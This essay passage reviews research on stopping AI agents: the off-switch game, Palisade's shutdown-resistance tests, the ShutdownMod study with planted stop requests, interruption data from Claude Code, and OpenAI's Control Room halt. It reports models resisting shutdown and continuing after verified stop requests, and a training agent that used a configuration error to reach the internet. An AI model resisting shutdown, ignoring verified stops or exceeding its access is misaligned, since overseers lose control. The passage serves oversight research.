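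Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder. Answer A deletes the old files at once, answer B asks first, and 73 out of 100 people choose A. The reward model then scores A 1 point above B, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The gap would be the same if 73,000 out of 100,000 people had chosen A, which is much stronger evidence. It would also be the same whether everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes chooses B by mistake, or 27 of the 100 would be badly upset to lose their files. A robot in the off-switch game would distinguish these possibilities and might ask before deleting anything. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and training the agent on those scores makes it more likely to delete the files without asking.

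Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a person makes mistakes, a machine will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than predicting a single score. They also object that the comparisons force people to choose between two answers even when they cannot rank them. Someone in that position may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which makes her look error-prone and weakens the machine's reason to defer to her.

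A language model can still express doubt, for example by writing that the user might want to keep some of the files, and an instruction to stop may change what it writes next. But this training doesn't ensure that those doubts follow Bayes' rule, or that the agent waits whenever waiting is worth more than acting. The off-switch theorem therefore doesn't predict whether the agent will accept a stop.

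### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of AI agents, published the best-known tests in September 2025. According to Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems.

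OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to accept it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when also told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

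Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, although developers use that prompt for standing instructions that normally outrank the user's. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in total and resistance rates of up to 97% for some models, even with explicit instructions to allow shutdown.

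Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied that the instructions were ambiguous. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes this as an alternative explanation to self-preservation. According to Thorstad, the resistance disappeared when the researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

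The second result is more informative. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when it learned that it would be wiped, whereas a model trying only to get the problems solved would have had less reason to resist if a better system was taking over. Thorstad adds that this was a single study of one task that involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model.

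These are good reasons not to infer a survival instinct, but the coffee robot in the first section had no such instinct and still disabled its button. Ambiguity is also a practical problem, because someone who needs to stop a machine quickly has no time to explain how and why it should comply.

Palisade Research repeated the test with a robot dog in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in February 2026. A language model controlled the dog, which had to patrol a room containing a large red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials on the real robot, the true rate there could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two results do not clearly differ. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate in simulation,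 but not to zero. A button on a separate circuit, like the one proposed for the coffee robot, would have stopped the dog whatever the model did.

### Requests that a model can check

A language model often receives an order to stop as text, so an agent that reads "stop now" in the middle of its work may not know whether the words came from its operator or from an attacker who planted them in a file. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, separated this uncertainty from unwillingness to stop by giving models a way to check who had sent the request.

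The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at some point, added a request to stop, and asked a model to continue. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that identified the trusted operator. The recordings came from a set of software bugs to fix, a set of command-line tasks, and real conversations between developers and a coding agent. Combining seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points gave 63,000 tests.

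Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on the bugs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the real conversations. In separate runs, the researchers removed the signature check. They also planted requests in files and query results, where a model should ignore them. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
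|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without a check, few models both reliably obeyed the operator and ignored planted text. For example, Fable 5 stopped for only one planted request but failed to stop for 23% of genuine ones. With the check, it stopped for every genuine request. The planted requests all used the wording that models obeyed most readily when it came from the operator, so other wordings might have stopped fewer models.

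The wording of the request made a large difference. Without the check, models ignored 31% of stop requests that cited a nearly exhausted text budget, but only 3% of those that announced an emergency halt by a human overseer. One Kimi model treated a budget message telling it to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

In the real conversations, 61% of the failures, or a little under 1% of all tests, came from models that carried on even after confirming the signature. Not all of the failures were refusals. In 18.5% of those for which the researchers could label a reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the reply that meant "postpone". In another 26%, it put the task first. On the command-line tasks, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, but most of these cases came from Qwen, and the model used the check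 in few of them. A model's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

If models resist stopping in order to finish the task, failures should become more common towards the end. That happened with the software bugs, where the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. On the command-line tasks, the rate peaked around the middle. Qwen's rate on those tasks fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it called fewer requests suspicious.

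The low rates in these tests don't contradict Palisade's high ones. Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model stops when told to, while Palisade measured whether it lets a shutdown mechanism work when the task is unfinished, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second. Both can mislead if models recognise that they are being tested. One reason to prefer the tests built from real conversations is that outside judges found them significantly harder to recognise as tests than those built from benchmarks. *The Law of Stop* points out that nobody has measured how often agents resist shutdown in real use.

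### What users' interruptions reveal

Better data exists on how often people stop agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, an agent that writes software. A turn lasted from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question, or the user interrupted it. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

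By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so a new user can reject a bad step before it happens. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. People who give the agent more freedom have to correct it by interrupting, so experienced users' interruptions don't necessarily mean they were less satisfied.

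This would mislead a program that treated every interruption as a penalty. If the agent behaved the same way with both groups, the program would record 50 penalties per 1,000 turns with new users and 90 with experienced ones. It would also have trouble interpreting the absence of an interruption. A new user who has just approved an action has had the chance to look at it, but someone who lets the agent run may be out of the room. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long.

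Claude also sorted the interruptions by reason. The commonest were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

The last three reasons account for 19% of interruptions. They resemble the person in the armchair deciding she no longer wants coffee, and an agent would be mistaken to treat them as objections to its work. Even a correction may concern facts the agent could not have known, rather than anything the user values. Claude assigned these categories based on its own reading of the conversations, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

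Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the fall probably happened because the agent needed less correction, rather than because people had stopped paying attention.

The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This resembles waiting in the off-switch game, but Anthropic trains Claude directly to ask when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

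An agent can use an interruption straight away, because the user's next message becomes part of the text it works from. The interruption affects later conversations only if something carries it over, such as further training or a saved note. An interruption followed by a correction would suit a reward model well, since what the agent was doing can be compared with what the user wanted instead, whereas a stop without a correction shows only what the agent was doing.

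### Halting a model without its cooperation

A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop the model without sending it a request. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system connected to all the company's research jobs in which models produce output, including training and testing. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop the job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, describes the accompanying protections, such as isolation and monitoring.

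A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the halt takes place in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into a particular program. The delay arises because the infrastructure checks whether a job still has permission to run and stores the result for a short time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, output from the most advanced models stops too, much as the coffee robot halts when it loses its remote control's signal.

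A large group of agents can still do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI used 10,000 of them together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each acted once every five seconds, they would take 70,000 more actions before the halt took effect.

People can take much longer than that to decide. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A faster halt shortens only the time between the decision to stop a job and the job stopping. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, without waiting for a person to decide.

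Control Room does not depend on what a model believes about its goal or the person stopping it, so neither a wrong reward model nor an unclear instruction weakens it. But it can't undo what an agent has already done, and a program the agent started on another computer may keep running, like the coffee robot's unconnected trolley. It also covers only computers that OpenAI controls. Anyone can download Qwen 3.8 27B, which failed to stop most often in the command-line tests, and its developer has no such switch for copies that other people run.

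The model learns nothing from the halt itself. If developers later train on the interrupted run, they have to decide how to score it. A score of 0 for being stopped would give the model the same reason to avoid a halt that the coffee robot had in the first section.
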